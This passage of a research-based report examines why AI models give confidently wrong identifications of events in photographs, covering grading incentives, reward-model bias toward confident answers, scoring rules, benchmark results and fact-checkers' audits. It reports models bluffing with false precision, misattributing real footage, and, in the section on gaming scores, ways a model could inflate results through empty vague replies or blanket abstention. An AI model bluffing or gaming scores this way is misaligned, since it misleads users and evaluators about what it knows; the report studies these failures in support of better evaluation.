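| Gemini 3 Pro | 71%, 61% | 28%, 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49%, 42% | 44%, 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49%, 36% | 47%, 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37%, 34% | 30%, 20% |

The check removed a third of Claude's errors and about two thirds of the other models'. It also lowered all four models' accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. Anyone evaluating a system for identifying events should therefore also ask for its error and abstention rates.

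### Marks for detail

Binary grading encourages a model to give an answer, and many graders also require that answer to be precise. Kalai and colleagues note that bluffs tend to be specific, such as "September 30" instead of "Sometime in autumn". "Sometime in autumn" would be correct for Kalai's own birthday, but a grader who wanted the day and month would give it no credit.

Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026) write in *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* that graders in tests of factual questions normally have one reference answer at one level of detail, and mark a broader answer wrong even if it is true. They cite earlier work led by Gal Yona, which found that models tend to be too specific.

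In the earlier example, a model was shown a picture of a flood, and its estimated confidence was 35% for Valencia and 85% for Spain. If the grader's reference answer is a town, "Valencia" has an expected score of 0.35 and "Spain" scores zero. If the grader accepts any true location, "Spain" becomes the better reply, with an expected score of 0.85, even though the model's confidence in each answer is the same as before.

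Human graders have had similar instructions. Goren and colleagues point out that developers of conversational systems often treated specificity as good in itself and told raters to prefer it, as Google did around 2020 with its chatbots Meena and LaMDA. The aim, reasonable for small talk, was to avoid bland replies such as "that's nice", which fit almost any conversation. But a rater who applies the same preference to questions about photographs will favour a named town over a country. According to Goren and colleagues, human or model judges in some tests of factual questions are also told to favour the more specific answer.

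### What human raters prefer

In *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, people rate or compare a chatbot's answers, and a second model, called a *reward model*, learns to predict their judgements. The developer then trains the chatbot to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. If the raters like confident answers, the chatbot can learn to sound confident.

For *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) asked one group of crowdworkers to rate the overall quality of 900 texts from 1 to 5, and another group to mark particular faults in them. The texts were summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, mostly written by language models. Refusing the request lowered the quality score more than any other fault, while factual errors lowered it much less.

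In a second experiment, Hosking and colleagues gave models hidden instructions to vary their style, for example to sound cautious or authoritative, and collected ratings of 1,500 texts. Texts that seemed more assertive tended to get higher quality scores, with a correlation of 0.68. The researchers acknowledge that the effect could run in either direction, since good texts may come across as more assertive.

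The researchers also checked a sample of the texts for factual errors and compared their findings with those of the crowdworkers. The crowdworkers missed more errors in assertive texts. They also thought the cautious texts contained more factual errors than texts written without any style instruction, when they actually contained fewer. The cautious texts were often shorter and made fewer claims that could be wrong.

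*Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) suggests that raters dislike doubt more than they like certainty. In collections of human preferences that developers had used for training, it reports that hedges such as "I think it's" appeared in 5.02% of the texts that raters rejected and 4.47% of those they chose. Emphatic phrases such as "I'm certain" were also slightly more common in the rejected texts. These differences are small, but a reward model can learn from a small difference if it recurs across enough examples.

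### What reward models prefer

*Relying on the Unreliable* also tested an open reward model trained on those preferences. The model scored questions about capital cities, each followed by the opening words of a reply. On its arbitrary scale, plain openings such as "The answer is" averaged 4.03, emphatic ones 0.82 and hedged ones −1.86.

In later experiments, reported in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024), researchers attached different confidence scores to identical answers. The reward models favoured the version with the higher confidence score, whether the answer was good or bad.

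Newer reward models still have this bias. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five of them, including the one from *Relying on the Unreliable*. They put the words "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" in front of answers to maths, reasoning and general knowledge questions. All five models scored wrong answers lower with this warning than without it, when a good reward model should score them higher. When the researchers hedged only the correct answer, the models' accuracy in picking it over a wrong one fell by an average of 22.6%.

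Fein and colleagues reduced the bias by finding a pattern in each reward model's activity that corresponded to hedging, and removing it. The models then tended to prefer plain answers on questions where they could tell right answers from wrong ones, and hedged answers where they could not. Developers can also change such preferences through the training data, but they sometimes overcorrect. An older reward model favoured long answers, and some newer ones, trained on data chosen to prevent this, prefer a short wrong answer to a long correct one.

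A reward model can penalize doubt without rewarding detail, and the evidence suggests that reward models favor vague answers more than people do. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) rewrote answers to 100 research questions so that they made many general claims instead of a few specific ones. They showed both versions to people, four reward models and three commercial chatbots acting as judges. The reward models and chatbots chose the vague version more often than people did, and the reward models disagreed with the majority of human raters on more than half of the pairs.

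These findings are compatible, because a vague answer can still sound confident, as in "Exercise supports health and enhances well-being". A reward model with both biases might give a good score to "This photograph shows the aftermath of a terrible tragedy" and a poor one to "I can't tell where this is". That is an inference, since neither study included questions about events or used photographs. If it is right, the pressure to name a town comes more from graders with a precise reference answer, and from instructions to prefer detail, than from reward models.

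### The hallucination tax

Developers now also train models on problems whose answers a program can check, such as maths and coding. No human rates the answers, but the reward often follows the rules of binary grading.

Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, measured how reinforcement finetuning affects how often models abstain. They trained four small open models on about 40,000 solvable competition maths problems. Each problem came with an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model didn't know the answer. A correct answer earned 1 point, and a wrong answer or "I don't know" earned 0.

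The researchers then gave the models questions that have no answer, such as maths problems with a necessary number removed. Before training, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, refused 30% of the unanswerable word problems. After training, it refused 8%. Refusals fell substantially in all four models and on all three sets of questions. These are the refusal rates after training:

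| Unanswerable questions | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths word problems | 1% | 8% | 0% | 0% |
| Factual questions | 1% | 9% | 16% | 1% |
| Altered competition problems | 1% | 2% | 0% | 0% |

Shi and colleagues call this loss the "hallucination tax". In some cases training cut refusals by more than 80%. But refusal rates were already low before training, between 0% and 20% when averaged over the three sets.

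In another run, the researchers replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable ones and gave the point for refusing those. Qwen2.5-7B then refused 81% of the unanswerable word problems instead of 1%. This is good evidence that the training reward caused the change, but not of which part of the training mattered. In the first run, refusals never earned a point and every problem had a solution, so the models may have learned either that guessing never scores worse than refusing or that every question has an answer. A test on solvable problems that are too hard for the model, with a small reward for abstaining, could distinguish the two explanations.

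Kalai and colleagues reprint OpenAI's 2023 charts of GPT-4's confidence on multiple-choice questions. The model was well calibrated after pretraining but less so after reinforcement learning. The charts compare the model before and after several changes at once, so they cannot isolate the effect of grading.

### How much do incentives explain?

One objection to the incentive account is that penalising errors is an old idea, as Kalai and colleagues admit. C. K. Chow analysed the trade-off between errors and rejections in recognition systems in 1970, and some exams, including earlier versions of the American SAT, deducted marks for wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues complain that the main scoreboards don't apply the idea, and their survey supports this. SimpleQA's designers recorded abstentions separately, but, they point out, others often quote only its accuracy figure.

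A more serious objection is that benchmark scores are only one of several influences on a model. OpenAI's own comparison supports this. The company released o4-mini and gpt-5-thinking-mini within months of each other, when the same kinds of leaderboard dominated the field, yet o4-mini abstained on 1% of questions and gpt-5-thinking-mini on 52%. Developers can evidently build a more cautious model despite those leaderboards if they want to.

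Kalai and colleagues accept that evaluations do not directly cause hallucinations. They argue that developers use scores to choose between datasets, designs and training methods, so they tend not to choose a method that reduces errors but also lowers accuracy. The consistency check shows that accuracy scores would count against one such method, but not that a company has rejected one for that reason. The claim that leaderboards have shaped commercial models still rests mainly on reasoning about incentives.

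Other parts of the account have experimental support. Shi and colleagues showed that training with binary rewards on solvable problems makes small models stop refusing. Fein and colleagues showed that a hedge by itself lowers an answer's reward. The SimpleQA rerun showed that a model can change how often it guesses when the prompt explains the grading. None of these experiments varied how specific an answer had to be to be rewarded, so the idea that strict grading trains models to give falsely precise answers is plausible but less well tested. Applying any of these findings to photographs of events requires a further inference.

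Users may also want a best guess. For someone trying to work out where a photograph was taken, "possibly Valencia" is more useful than a refusal because they can check it. A cautious model can still guess when asked, as GPT-5-mini did in the SimpleQA rerun. But users rarely say how sure they want a model to be, as Kalai and colleagues concede, so its default behaviour matters.

An unlabelled guess is risky because people take it for knowledge. In an experiment from *Relying on the Unreliable*, 25 people saw questions about obscure capital cities and the opening words of an AI's reply, then chose whether to rely on the reply or look up the answer later. They relied on replies with plain openings such as "The answer is" nearly 90% of the time, about as often as when the opening expressed certainty. When the reply began with a hedge, they chose to look up the answer about 90% of the time.

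Labelling guesses as uncertain helps if the labels are in the right places. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), researchers first hedged every wrong contribution from an AI partner and no correct ones. People's acceptance of the wrong contributions fell from 59% to 34%, while acceptance of correct ones barely changed. The researchers then placed hedges based on the AI's own uncertainty, and 13 of the 42 hedges landed on correct contributions. Acceptance fell by about 16 percentage points for flagged errors and 18 points for correct contributions, and neither change was statistically significant. A user who asks for a best guess therefore still depends on how well the model can tell its weak guesses from its strong ones.

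## Scoring answers so that false precision costs more than vagueness

Suppose a model can place a photograph in Iran but can't identify the town. A grader who wants "Iran" to score better than a guess at the town has to decide how much credit to give a correct but broader answer and how much to penalize a wrong one.

### A general payoff

Let a correct exact answer earn 1 point, a correct coarser answer g points (somewhere between 0 and 1) and an abstention 0, and let any wrong answer lose L points. If the model has a probability p of being right about the city and q of being right about the country, its expected scores are

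naming the city: p − L(1 − p)

naming the country: gq − L(1 − q)

abstaining: 0

Some algebra then shows when each reply is best:

- Naming the city beats abstaining when p > L/(1 + L).
- Naming the country beats abstaining when q > L/(g + L).
- Naming the country beats naming the city when q/p > (1 + L)/(g + L).

Suppose a model is 40% sure of the city and 80% sure of the country, and the correct country is worth half a point. The table gives the model's expected scores under four grading rules. AA-Omniscience, a knowledge test described below, subtracts a point for an error and gives nothing for a partly correct answer.

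| Grading rule | City | Country | Abstention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binary grading | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| Partial credit, no penalty (g = 0.5, L = 0) | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |
| AA-Omniscience (g = 0, L = 1) | −0.2 | −0.2 | 0 |
| Partial credit and a penalty (g = 0.5, L = 1) | −0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |

Only the last rule makes the country the best answer, with an expected score of 0.8 × 0.5 − 0.2 × 1 = 0.2. With partial credit alone, the city and the country tie, because the country is twice as likely to be right but worth half as much. If the model were 45% sure of the city, guessing the city would score higher. With a penalty alone, the model scores best by saying nothing, so the reader never learns the country, which the model would probably have gotten right.

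Raising the penalty further doesn't help. In this example, naming the country is the best choice for any penalty between 0 and 2, but above 2 the model should abstain. At a penalty of 3, naming the country has an expected score of −0.2. A grader who prefers broad answers to abstentions therefore needs a moderate penalty or more generous partial credit.

The partial credit also has to depend on the level of detail the model chose. If a wrong city in the right country earned half a point, a model that named the right city 40% of the time and a wrong city in the right country another 40% would average 0.6 before the penalty. Naming only the country would average 0.4, with the same penalty, so the scoring would reward the model for always naming a city. Gemini's "Tehran" for the Minab photograph should therefore count as an error, even though both cities are in Iran. Scoring a guess by its distance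 from the true spot has a similar weakness if every reply has to be a point on the map.

### Telling the model what a mistake costs

With a penalty of L, an exact answer is worth giving only if the model's confidence is above L/(1 + L). Kalai and colleagues start from the other end. They choose a confidence threshold t and set the penalty at t/(1 − t), so that the expected score of answering is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

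This is positive exactly when p is greater than t. The penalty is 1 at a threshold of 0.5, 3 at 0.75 (the paper mistakenly prints 2) and 9 at 0.9. A threshold of 0 is binary grading.

Kalai and colleagues mainly propose stating the threshold and the penalty in each question's instructions, as India's JEE entrance exam and the American AMC mathematics contests do for human candidates. A single model can then adapt to whatever penalty is stated and do well under all of them. When the penalty is hidden, a cautious model scores best under one penalty and a bold model under another, and developers will argue over which penalty is fair. Kalai and colleagues also want stated thresholds in established tests such as SWE-bench, because if they appeared only in a separate hallucination test, the main tests would still reward guesses.

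A grader can check whether a model adapts to the confidence threshold, t, by asking the same questions with several thresholds and comparing the error rates. Kalai and colleagues use the term *behavioural calibration* for the desired behaviour, which is to give the most useful response in which the model's confidence is at least t. The model never has to state a percentage. The definition also allows coarser answers, since "Iran" may be the most useful response that meets the threshold, but only if the grader accepts it as correct.

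*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) uses a version with smaller numbers, in which a correct answer earns 1 − t, a wrong one loses t and an abstention earns 0. At a threshold of 0.85, a correct answer earns 0.15 and a wrong one loses 0.85. These are the original scores multiplied by 1 − t, so the best reply to any question stays the same. The scaling matters when averaging over several thresholds, because an error in the original version loses 9 points at a threshold of 0.9 and 1 point at 0.5, so results at high thresholds can dominate the average. He, He and colleagues (2026) describe this problem in training in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, and a leaderboard that averaged the raw scores would presumably have it too.

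Stating a threshold achieves little if it doesn't change how the model answers. He and colleagues report that models trained with an earlier method behaved almost identically whatever threshold they were given. With a new method, a small model abstained on about 19% of questions at a threshold of 0.1 and about 49% at 0.9, averaged over eight benchmarks. The share of its answers that were right rose from about 68% to 81%, which is real progress but still well short of the 90% required at the highest threshold.

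A model that isn't told the penalty for wrong answers still needs some confidence threshold for answering. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) estimated GPT-4o's confidence in its answers to a set of questions, then gave it the option to abstain. It was as likely to abstain as to answer when its confidence was about 77%. By the formula above, GPT-4o behaved as if a wrong answer lost a little over three times as many points as a correct answer gained. That is stricter than AA-Omniscience and far stricter than binary grading, but the result comes from one older model on one kind of task.

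### Accepting answers at several levels

A grader that gives credit for "Iran" needs a list of correct answers at different levels of detail. Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Narrowing the Knowledge Evaluation Gap*, built such lists for a test they call GRANOLA. When a model is asked where the actress Fiona Lewis was born, "Westcliff-on-Sea", "Essex" and "England" all count as correct.

GRANOLA produces two scores. Accuracy is the share of answers that match any level on the list. Informativeness gives a match at level i a credit of

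exp(−λ(i − 1))

where level 1 is the most detailed. The grader chooses λ, which sets how quickly the credit shrinks. With λ = 0.69, Westcliff-on-Sea earns 1, Essex 0.5 and England 0.25. Wrong answers and abstentions both earn 0.

The researchers started with 12,452 existing questions about people, places, books and companies. For each question, they gave a language model short descriptions from Wikidata, a free database of facts, and asked it to write broader versions of the reference answer. The resulting lists have 2.9 answers on average. In a manual check of 124 questions, every listed answer was factually correct, but 6% of the questions had an answer too vague to be useful ("a music label") and 9% had answers in the wrong order.

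Accepting broader answers made little difference at first. Google's PaLM 2-L matched the most detailed answer on 49.5% of questions and a broader one on only 5.6%, and got the remaining 44.9% wrong. It rarely gave broad answers, so the new grading had little to credit. When the researchers combined several of the model's answers into one that fitted them all, the gap between ordinary accuracy and GRANOLA accuracy grew to nearly 20 points. The models had more knowledge than single-level grading could detect, and their tendency to answer in full detail had hidden it.

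This was clearest for obscure subjects. With the combined answers, ordinary accuracy fell steeply as the subject's Wikipedia page became less popular, while GRANOLA accuracy levelled off. The model could still give correct but less specific answers about people and places whose details it had never learned. If this carries over to events, a model that can't name a village may often be able to name the province, and a test of village names alone would miss that.

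The experiment also compares broader answers with abstention. PaLM 2-M, a smaller model, got about 50% of the questions wrong when it answered normally. Telling it that it could say "I don't know" cut errors to 35–37%, as did combining its answers into broader ones. But combining answers gave readers more information for roughly the same number of errors. It left only 7% of the questions unanswered, compared with about 20% when the model was told it could abstain, and produced correct broad answers to about 20% of them, compared with 5%.

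GRANOLA's informativeness score gives a wrong answer the same 0 as an abstention, so training or choosing a model on that score alone does not discourage guessing. Yona and colleagues make up for this by reporting accuracy next to it, but a single score would need to penalize wrong answers.

### Credit for how much an answer narrows things down

GRANOLA's credit depends on a number that the grader picks. Ellinger and Groh instead calculate it from how much uncertainty an answer removes:

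credit = log(range before the answer / range after it) ÷ log(range before the answer / range after the finest answer)

For dates, they start from a range of 1,000 years. The finest answer is a day, or 1/365 of a year, so it divides the range by 365,000. The year divides it by 1,000 and the decade by 100, which gives

- day: log 365,000 / log 365,000 = 1
- year: log 1,000 / log 365,000 = 0.539
- decade: log 100 / log 365,000 = 0.360

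For places, the scoring starts from the 1,092 cities in the data on famous people's births and deaths. Naming the country leaves a geometric mean of 32 possible cities and earns a credit of 0.505, so the half point in the worked case was about right by this measure. A wrong answer loses 1 point at every level, and no answer scores 0.

The last column of the table below is calculated from their credits, and contains the confidence at which an answer starts to beat abstention.

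| Answer | Credit if right | Confidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Day or city | 1 | 50% |
| Region | 0.796 | 56% |
| Month | 0.733 | 58% |
| Year | 0.539 | 65% |
| Country | 0.505 | 66% |
| Decade | 0.360 | 74% |
| Continent | 0.181 | 85% |
| Century | 0.180 | 85% |

The less an answer tells the reader, the surer the model has to be of it. In the earlier flood photograph example, the model was 35% confident in Valencia and 85% confident in Spain, and all 20 of its guesses were in Europe. "Valencia" has an expected score of −0.30, "Spain" 0.28 and "Europe" at most 0.18. The score therefore favours the intermediate answer, "Spain", without anyone having decided in advance that countries are the right level of detail.

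Changing the penalty for errors can change which model scores higher. Ellinger and Groh trained Ministral 3 3B to give less specific answers when it was unsure, then scored its answers about places with and without a penalty for errors. Training raised the average score from −0.12 to 0.05 with the penalty, but lowered it from 0.44 to 0.11 without it. The trained model gave far fewer correct details but also made far fewer mistakes, and the score without a penalty counts only the correct details.

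A starting range of a thousand years makes sense for a list that includes medieval kings, but it may be too long for news photographs, since most pictures that people ask chatbots about are fairly recent. If the grader starts from 20 years instead, naming the correct year scores 0.34 instead of 0.54, and naming the correct decade scores only 0.08. "The 2020s" should score that low for a photograph that was obviously taken with a phone.

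The credit for naming a country has a similar problem. It is the same for a tiny country as for a huge one, although naming the tiny one narrows down the location much more. The credit is an average over the birthplaces and deathplaces of famous people, and is calculated as if every city were equally likely beforehand. A grader of event reports could instead use the places in a conflict or disaster database.

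### How people choose a level of detail

People also choose how precise to be when they answer a question. Yona and colleagues give the example of a date of birth. A parent gives their child's full date of birth, someone who knows only a little about a celebrity gives the year or the decade, and someone who has never heard of the person says so.

In experiments published in 2002, Morris Goldsmith, Asher Koriat and a colleague let people choose how precisely to answer questions. People gave up precision when they had little confidence in the precise answer. Their choices fitted a simple rule of giving the most precise answer that met a minimum level of confidence.

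That rule is sensible but doesn't always maximise the score. Suppose a model is 55% sure of the city and 95% sure of the country. A correct city earns 1 point, a correct country earns half a point, and a wrong answer loses 1 point. Someone who requires at least 50% confidence would name the city, for an expected score of 0.10, but naming the country has an expected score of about 0.43. When the penalty for wrong answers is heavy, a precise answer can be more likely right than wrong and still have a lower expected score than a vaguer one.

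People who receive answers may prefer a narrow estimate that is wrong to a wide one that is right. In a 1995 study, Ilan Yaniv and Dean Foster asked people to compare two estimates of how many countries belonged to the United Nations in the late 1980s. Most preferred "between 140 and 150" to "between 50 and 300", although the true number was 159. Yaniv and Foster explained such preferences as a trade-off in which people compare the size of the miss with the width of the estimate and also give credit for narrowness.

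For numbers, it is reasonable to prefer a precise answer that is slightly wrong to a vague one that is right. If an attack killed 159 people, a reader who hears "140 to 150" has a better idea of its scale than one who hears "50 to 300". But a wrong town or culprit is seldom close enough to the truth to be useful in this way. If graders set the credit for coarse answers by asking people which reply they prefer, they may apply a preference for precision that makes sense for death tolls to names, where it does harm.

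### AA-Omniscience

The best-known public test that penalises wrong answers is AA-Omniscience, from the testing company Artificial Analysis. The original version, described in *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software, science and the humanities. An automated system based on GPT-5 wrote the questions from authoritative sources, then revised or removed those that were ambiguous or too easy. The models have no access to the web or other tools. They are told that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer, but not how large the penalty for a wrong answer is.

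A second model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, sorts each reply into one of four groups. With c correct, p partly correct and i incorrect answers and a abstentions, the score is

Omniscience Index = 100 × (c − i)/(c + p + i + a)

It runs from −100 to 100, and a model scores 0 if it is wrong as often as it is right. The *hallucination rate* is the share of questions not answered correctly on which the model gave a wrong answer, instead of a partial answer or an abstention:

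hallucination rate = i/(p + i + a)

The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model didn't answer correctly, including those it declined to answer. A model that answers 90 of 100 questions correctly, gets 8 wrong and abstains on 2 therefore has a hallucination rate of 80%, even though it gave only 8 wrong answers.

At launch in November 2025, only three of 36 models scored above 0. Claude 4.1 Opus led with 4.8 and got 36% of the questions right. GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting and Grok 4 each got 39% right, but their hallucination rates were 81% and 64%. Claude 4.5 Haiku, a small and cheap model, got only 16% right but scored higher than GPT-5 at that setting because its hallucination rate was 26%.

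Soon afterwards Gemini 3 Pro took the lead with a score of 13, as The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reports. It led because it answered more questions correctly, with accuracy 14 points above Grok 4's. *Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Nano Banana Pro Boast Best-in-Class Multimodal Reasoning* gives its hallucination rate as 88%, which means it guessed nearly every time it lacked an answer, although the test was meant to discourage guessing. With a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer, a model that answers everything still earns a positive score if more than half of its answers are right.

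Models have improved a lot since then. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis moved AA-Omniscience to version 1.1 and removed questions that had become too easy, which lowered most scores. On the *AA-Omniscience v1.1* page, Gemini 4 Carbon leads with 54, ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. The lowest hallucination rates are 4% for Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 14% for Command A+. Among the highest are 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort, reported in Artificial Analysis' November post *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, and 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, reported in an October post.

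The published figures are enough to work out roughly how often the three leaders were right and wrong, and how they would have scored with other penalties:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Hallucination rate | Score, penalty 0.5 | Score, penalty 1 | Score, penalty 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59% | 5% | 11% | 56 | 54 | 45 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65% | 17% | 50% | 57 | 48 | 13 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 69% | 57 | 46 | 2 |

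With a penalty of half a point, the three models are practically tied. With a penalty of 3, which corresponds to a confidence threshold of 75%, Gemini is far ahead. (The models might have answered differently if the prompt had mentioned the penalty.) Fable answers the most questions correctly, but it gives wrong answers to more than two thirds of the questions it doesn't get right, a higher rate than Astra's. Someone choosing a model to caption photographs would want to check the second column as well as the headline score.

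AA-Omniscience gives models little reason to offer coarser answers. A partly correct answer scores 0, the same as an abstention, and it is hard to predict whether a coarser answer will be graded partly correct or incorrect. If the reference answer is 24.8, "25" counts as partly correct. But the instructions to the grading model include a question about a software version whose answer is 1.5.0, where "1.5" counts as incorrect because it is incomplete. A model that answered "Iran" when the reference was "Minab" could score 0, as if it had abstained, or lose a point, depending on how the grading model applied these examples.

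The test also covers little news, since fewer than 2% of the original questions concern facts that first became available in 2025. A low hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience is a good sign about a model's general behavior, but it is weaker evidence of how the model handles photographs of recent events.

### Gaming a score by being vague

Any scoring rule that rewards caution also creates an incentive for useless caution, the simplest form of which is to answer nothing. Jackson and colleagues point out that a model that abstained from every AA-Omniscience question would have scored 0 at launch and ranked fourth of 36. No model came close to doing this, since even the one that abstained most attempted 42% of the questions. The top score is now 54, so a score of 0 would no longer look impressive.

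Jackson and colleagues suggest cutting the penalty for a wrong answer to half a point in a future version, so that models that answer would score higher relative to one that never does. For event reports, this seems the wrong fix. Guessing would raise a model's expected score once its confidence passed about 33%, instead of 50%, so some of the guessing would return. Giving credit for correct but less specific answers would also help a cautious model outscore one that never answers, without reducing the penalty for wild guesses.

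The hallucination rate is easier to game than the index, because a model that never answers has a rate of 0%. On an older version of the Artificial Analysis leaderboard, MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest rate, at 1%. A model that small is unlikely to know many of the answers, so it probably declined almost every question. Partial answers also lower the rate, since they count as neither correct nor wrong. The rate is informative only alongside the share of questions the model got right.

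Vague answers can win under a scoring rule that doesn't require them to say much. Ellinger and Groh compared pairs of answers under one such rule: a correct answer beats an abstention, an abstention beats a wrong answer, and the more detailed of two correct answers wins. They then tested a baseline that always gave an empty stock reply, such as "was written by an author" for a question about who wrote a book, or "was married to someone" for a question about a spouse. It won more often than it lost against all four of their trained models. Against Gemma 4 31B, the largest, it won 64% of comparisons and lost 32%. Always saying "I don't know" beat three of the four models, losing only to Qwen3.5-9B.

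The empty replies score highest because the rule only ranks answers. A correct answer beats a wrong one by the same margin whether it names the book's author or just confirms that the book had one. Ellinger and Groh's other score, based on information, is much harder to raise with vague answers. When they replaced the dates given by LFM2.5-1.2B, a very small model, with centuries, its accuracy rose from 14% to 87%. But its average information-based score was 0.03 per question, because a correct century earns only 0.18 points and each remaining error still loses a full point.

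The general remedy is to give no credit for anything the question already implies. To test for this, Yona and colleagues hide the name in the question, leaving "Where was [X] born?", and call an answer trivial if someone could still give it, as with "Earth". For a photograph, a comparable test would be whether someone could write the answer from a plain description of the scene. "A cemetery with fresh graves" describes the Minab picture accurately but does not identify the cemetery, so it should get no credit for the location.

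Lucky broad guesses are harder to rule out. Yona and colleagues warn that a model could guess "Russia" for anyone with a Russian-sounding name and be right fairly often without knowing anything about the person. Guessing is harder to distinguish from knowledge in photographs, because the script on a shop sign is real evidence about the country. A grader could compare the model with a simple program that always names the most common country for that kind of event, and give credit only if the model does better.

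A model can also hedge by listing alternatives, such as "York or Bath" or ten different cities. Ellinger and Groh give no credit for conflicting alternatives, which prevents abuse but discards information. Their formula could easily handle lists. Naming two of 1,092 cities would score about 0.90 if one was right, and naming all of them would score zero.

### Should a wrong culprit cost more than a wrong city?

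All of these rules apply the same penalty to every error. Kalai and colleagues say that the ideal penalty would reflect the likely harm in the real world, but call this impractical because the harm depends on the problem, the application and the users. They are probably right about general benchmarks. But a newsroom or a human rights group that builds its own system knows its application and its users, so it can set larger penalties for errors likely to do more harm.

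A false accusation usually does more damage than a false location because it can harm a person or group that had no part in the conversation and no chance to object. A wrong location mostly misleads the person who asked. But when some people already call a photograph fake, as with the one from Minab, naming the wrong place can make a real atrocity look like a hoax.

Correctly naming a culprit can also be worth more than correctly naming a city, which lowers the confidence the model needs before giving a name. If a right answer earns V points and a wrong one loses L, the model should answer when its confidence is above L/(V + L). Tripling both V and L doesn't change this threshold, so culprits need a higher one than cities only if the harm of a false accusation grows by a larger factor than the value of a true one. That seems right in most cases, since a reader who gets no name today can usually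 get it later from an investigation, while an accusation is hard to take back once it has spread.

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong place loses 1, and a wrong culprit loses 9. A model that is 80% sure of both should name the city, for an expected score of 0.6, but not the culprit, where the expected score is −1. If a published investigation later raises its confidence to 99%, naming the culprit has an expected score of 0.9. The higher penalty delays the accusation without ruling it out, whereas a ban on naming culprits would protect the guilty.

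Grading each field separately also matters, because a total doesn't show which field was wrong. Suppose a model gets the event, place, date and death toll right but accuses the wrong army. If a grader gives 1 point for each correct field and deducts 1 for each error, the model scores 3 out of 5. If the grader deducts 9 for the false accusation, the model scores −5, but a separate count of false accusations would still be more useful to an editor.

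Less specific answers work well for places and dates but can make matters worse when the question is who was responsible. "Spain" is a safer answer than "Valencia", whereas replacing a suspect's name with a nationality or religion spreads the accusation to millions of people and may tell the reader very little about who did it. A better fallback is to report who accuses whom, as in the first days after the strike on the Minab school. A grader could give such an answer partial credit, just as "Iran" gets partial credit for a place.

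The instructions could give a separate threshold for each field, for example 50% for the city and 95% for the culprit. This extends Kalai and colleagues' proposal and would need testing. The model trained by He and colleagues was right only about 81% of the time when the instructions required 90%, so a model given a 95% threshold might make many more false accusations than the threshold implies. Until models follow such thresholds reliably, a system that names culprits would be safer if it also required a source that the reader can check.

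## Testing whether a model names events it cannot identify

To measure how often a model invents details of an event, a tester needs pictures the model cannot identify and a reliable record of what they show. Fact-checkers regularly have both because they trace miscaptioned pictures. Their audits use real material that people are still asking about, but seldom produce an error rate. Academic benchmarks do, but often under rules that don't let the model answer "I don't know".

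### Two frames from one video game

Full Fact's *Google Lens's AI overviews shared misleading information about images* (2025) tested Google Lens, an image search tool, on stills from misleading videos that Full Fact had already investigated. Lens sometimes shows an AI-written summary, called an AI Overview, above the search results. For at least ten of the videos, the summary gave false information about the still or failed to identify it as fake.

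One of the clips came from Arma 3, a military simulation game. People had shared it claiming it showed American forces firing at a Chinese plane. Full Fact ran searches on two frames taken moments apart. The AI Overview for one frame described a gun defence system intercepting incoming projectiles, and the overview for the other described the launch of a SpaceX Falcon Heavy rocket.

Google replied that the visual search results were at fault because they included web pages and posts that paired a matching picture with false information, and added that AI Overviews rarely hallucinate. The search explanation fits four of the clips well, since their summaries repeated false captions already in circulation. One, for example, identified a beach in Goa as Dover. The explanation fits the game clip less well, because neither the gun nor the rocket appears in the claim that people were sharing. The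 search may have returned similar-looking pictures of a real gun and a real rocket, in which case the summary relied too heavily on the resemblance. Checking this would require the search results behind each answer, so anyone who runs such a test should save them.

The links in an answer also need checking. After a stabbing attack on a train near Huntingdon, England, in November 2025, Lens described an AI-made picture of an injured man as a "still from a BBC News report", according to Full Fact's *Fact check*. Lens linked to a real BBC article about the attack, but the article did not contain the picture.

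### Thirty-nine errors in five months

In February 2026 Full Fact began a more systematic trial. Just before publishing a fact check, its reporters asked Grok, ChatGPT and several Gemini models a neutrally worded question about the claim. They asked again after publication to see whether the answers had improved. In the first five months they recorded 39 major errors, 33 before publication and six afterwards.

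Many of the errors involved fake pictures that a model accepted as real. In ten of the 33 earlier entries, which are closer to the Minab case, a model attached real footage or a real photograph to the wrong event, place or date. Grok identified a 2022 fire in Saudi Arabia as one in Tel Aviv during Iran's missile attacks on Israel. It said a traffic jam in Armenia showed people leaving Crimea because of fuel shortages, and Gemini 2.5 Pro said the same traffic jam was at the Burning Man festival in Nevada in September 2023. Gemini 2.5 Pro also identified a Corpus Christi procession in Poland as a protest by Polish farmers, so it had the country right but the event wrong.

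Another video showed a fire close to Glasgow's Central Station. Grok wrongly placed it in Tel Aviv and blamed Iranian missiles, while ChatGPT matched it to a residential fire on a named street in the same city. According to ChatGPT's answer, the Israeli outlet N12 first showed that fire on 26 October 2024. A Gemini model also dated the footage to October 2024. Models from two companies are unlikely to give the same wrong month by chance, so both may have used the same web page or post, although Full Fact did not trace one.

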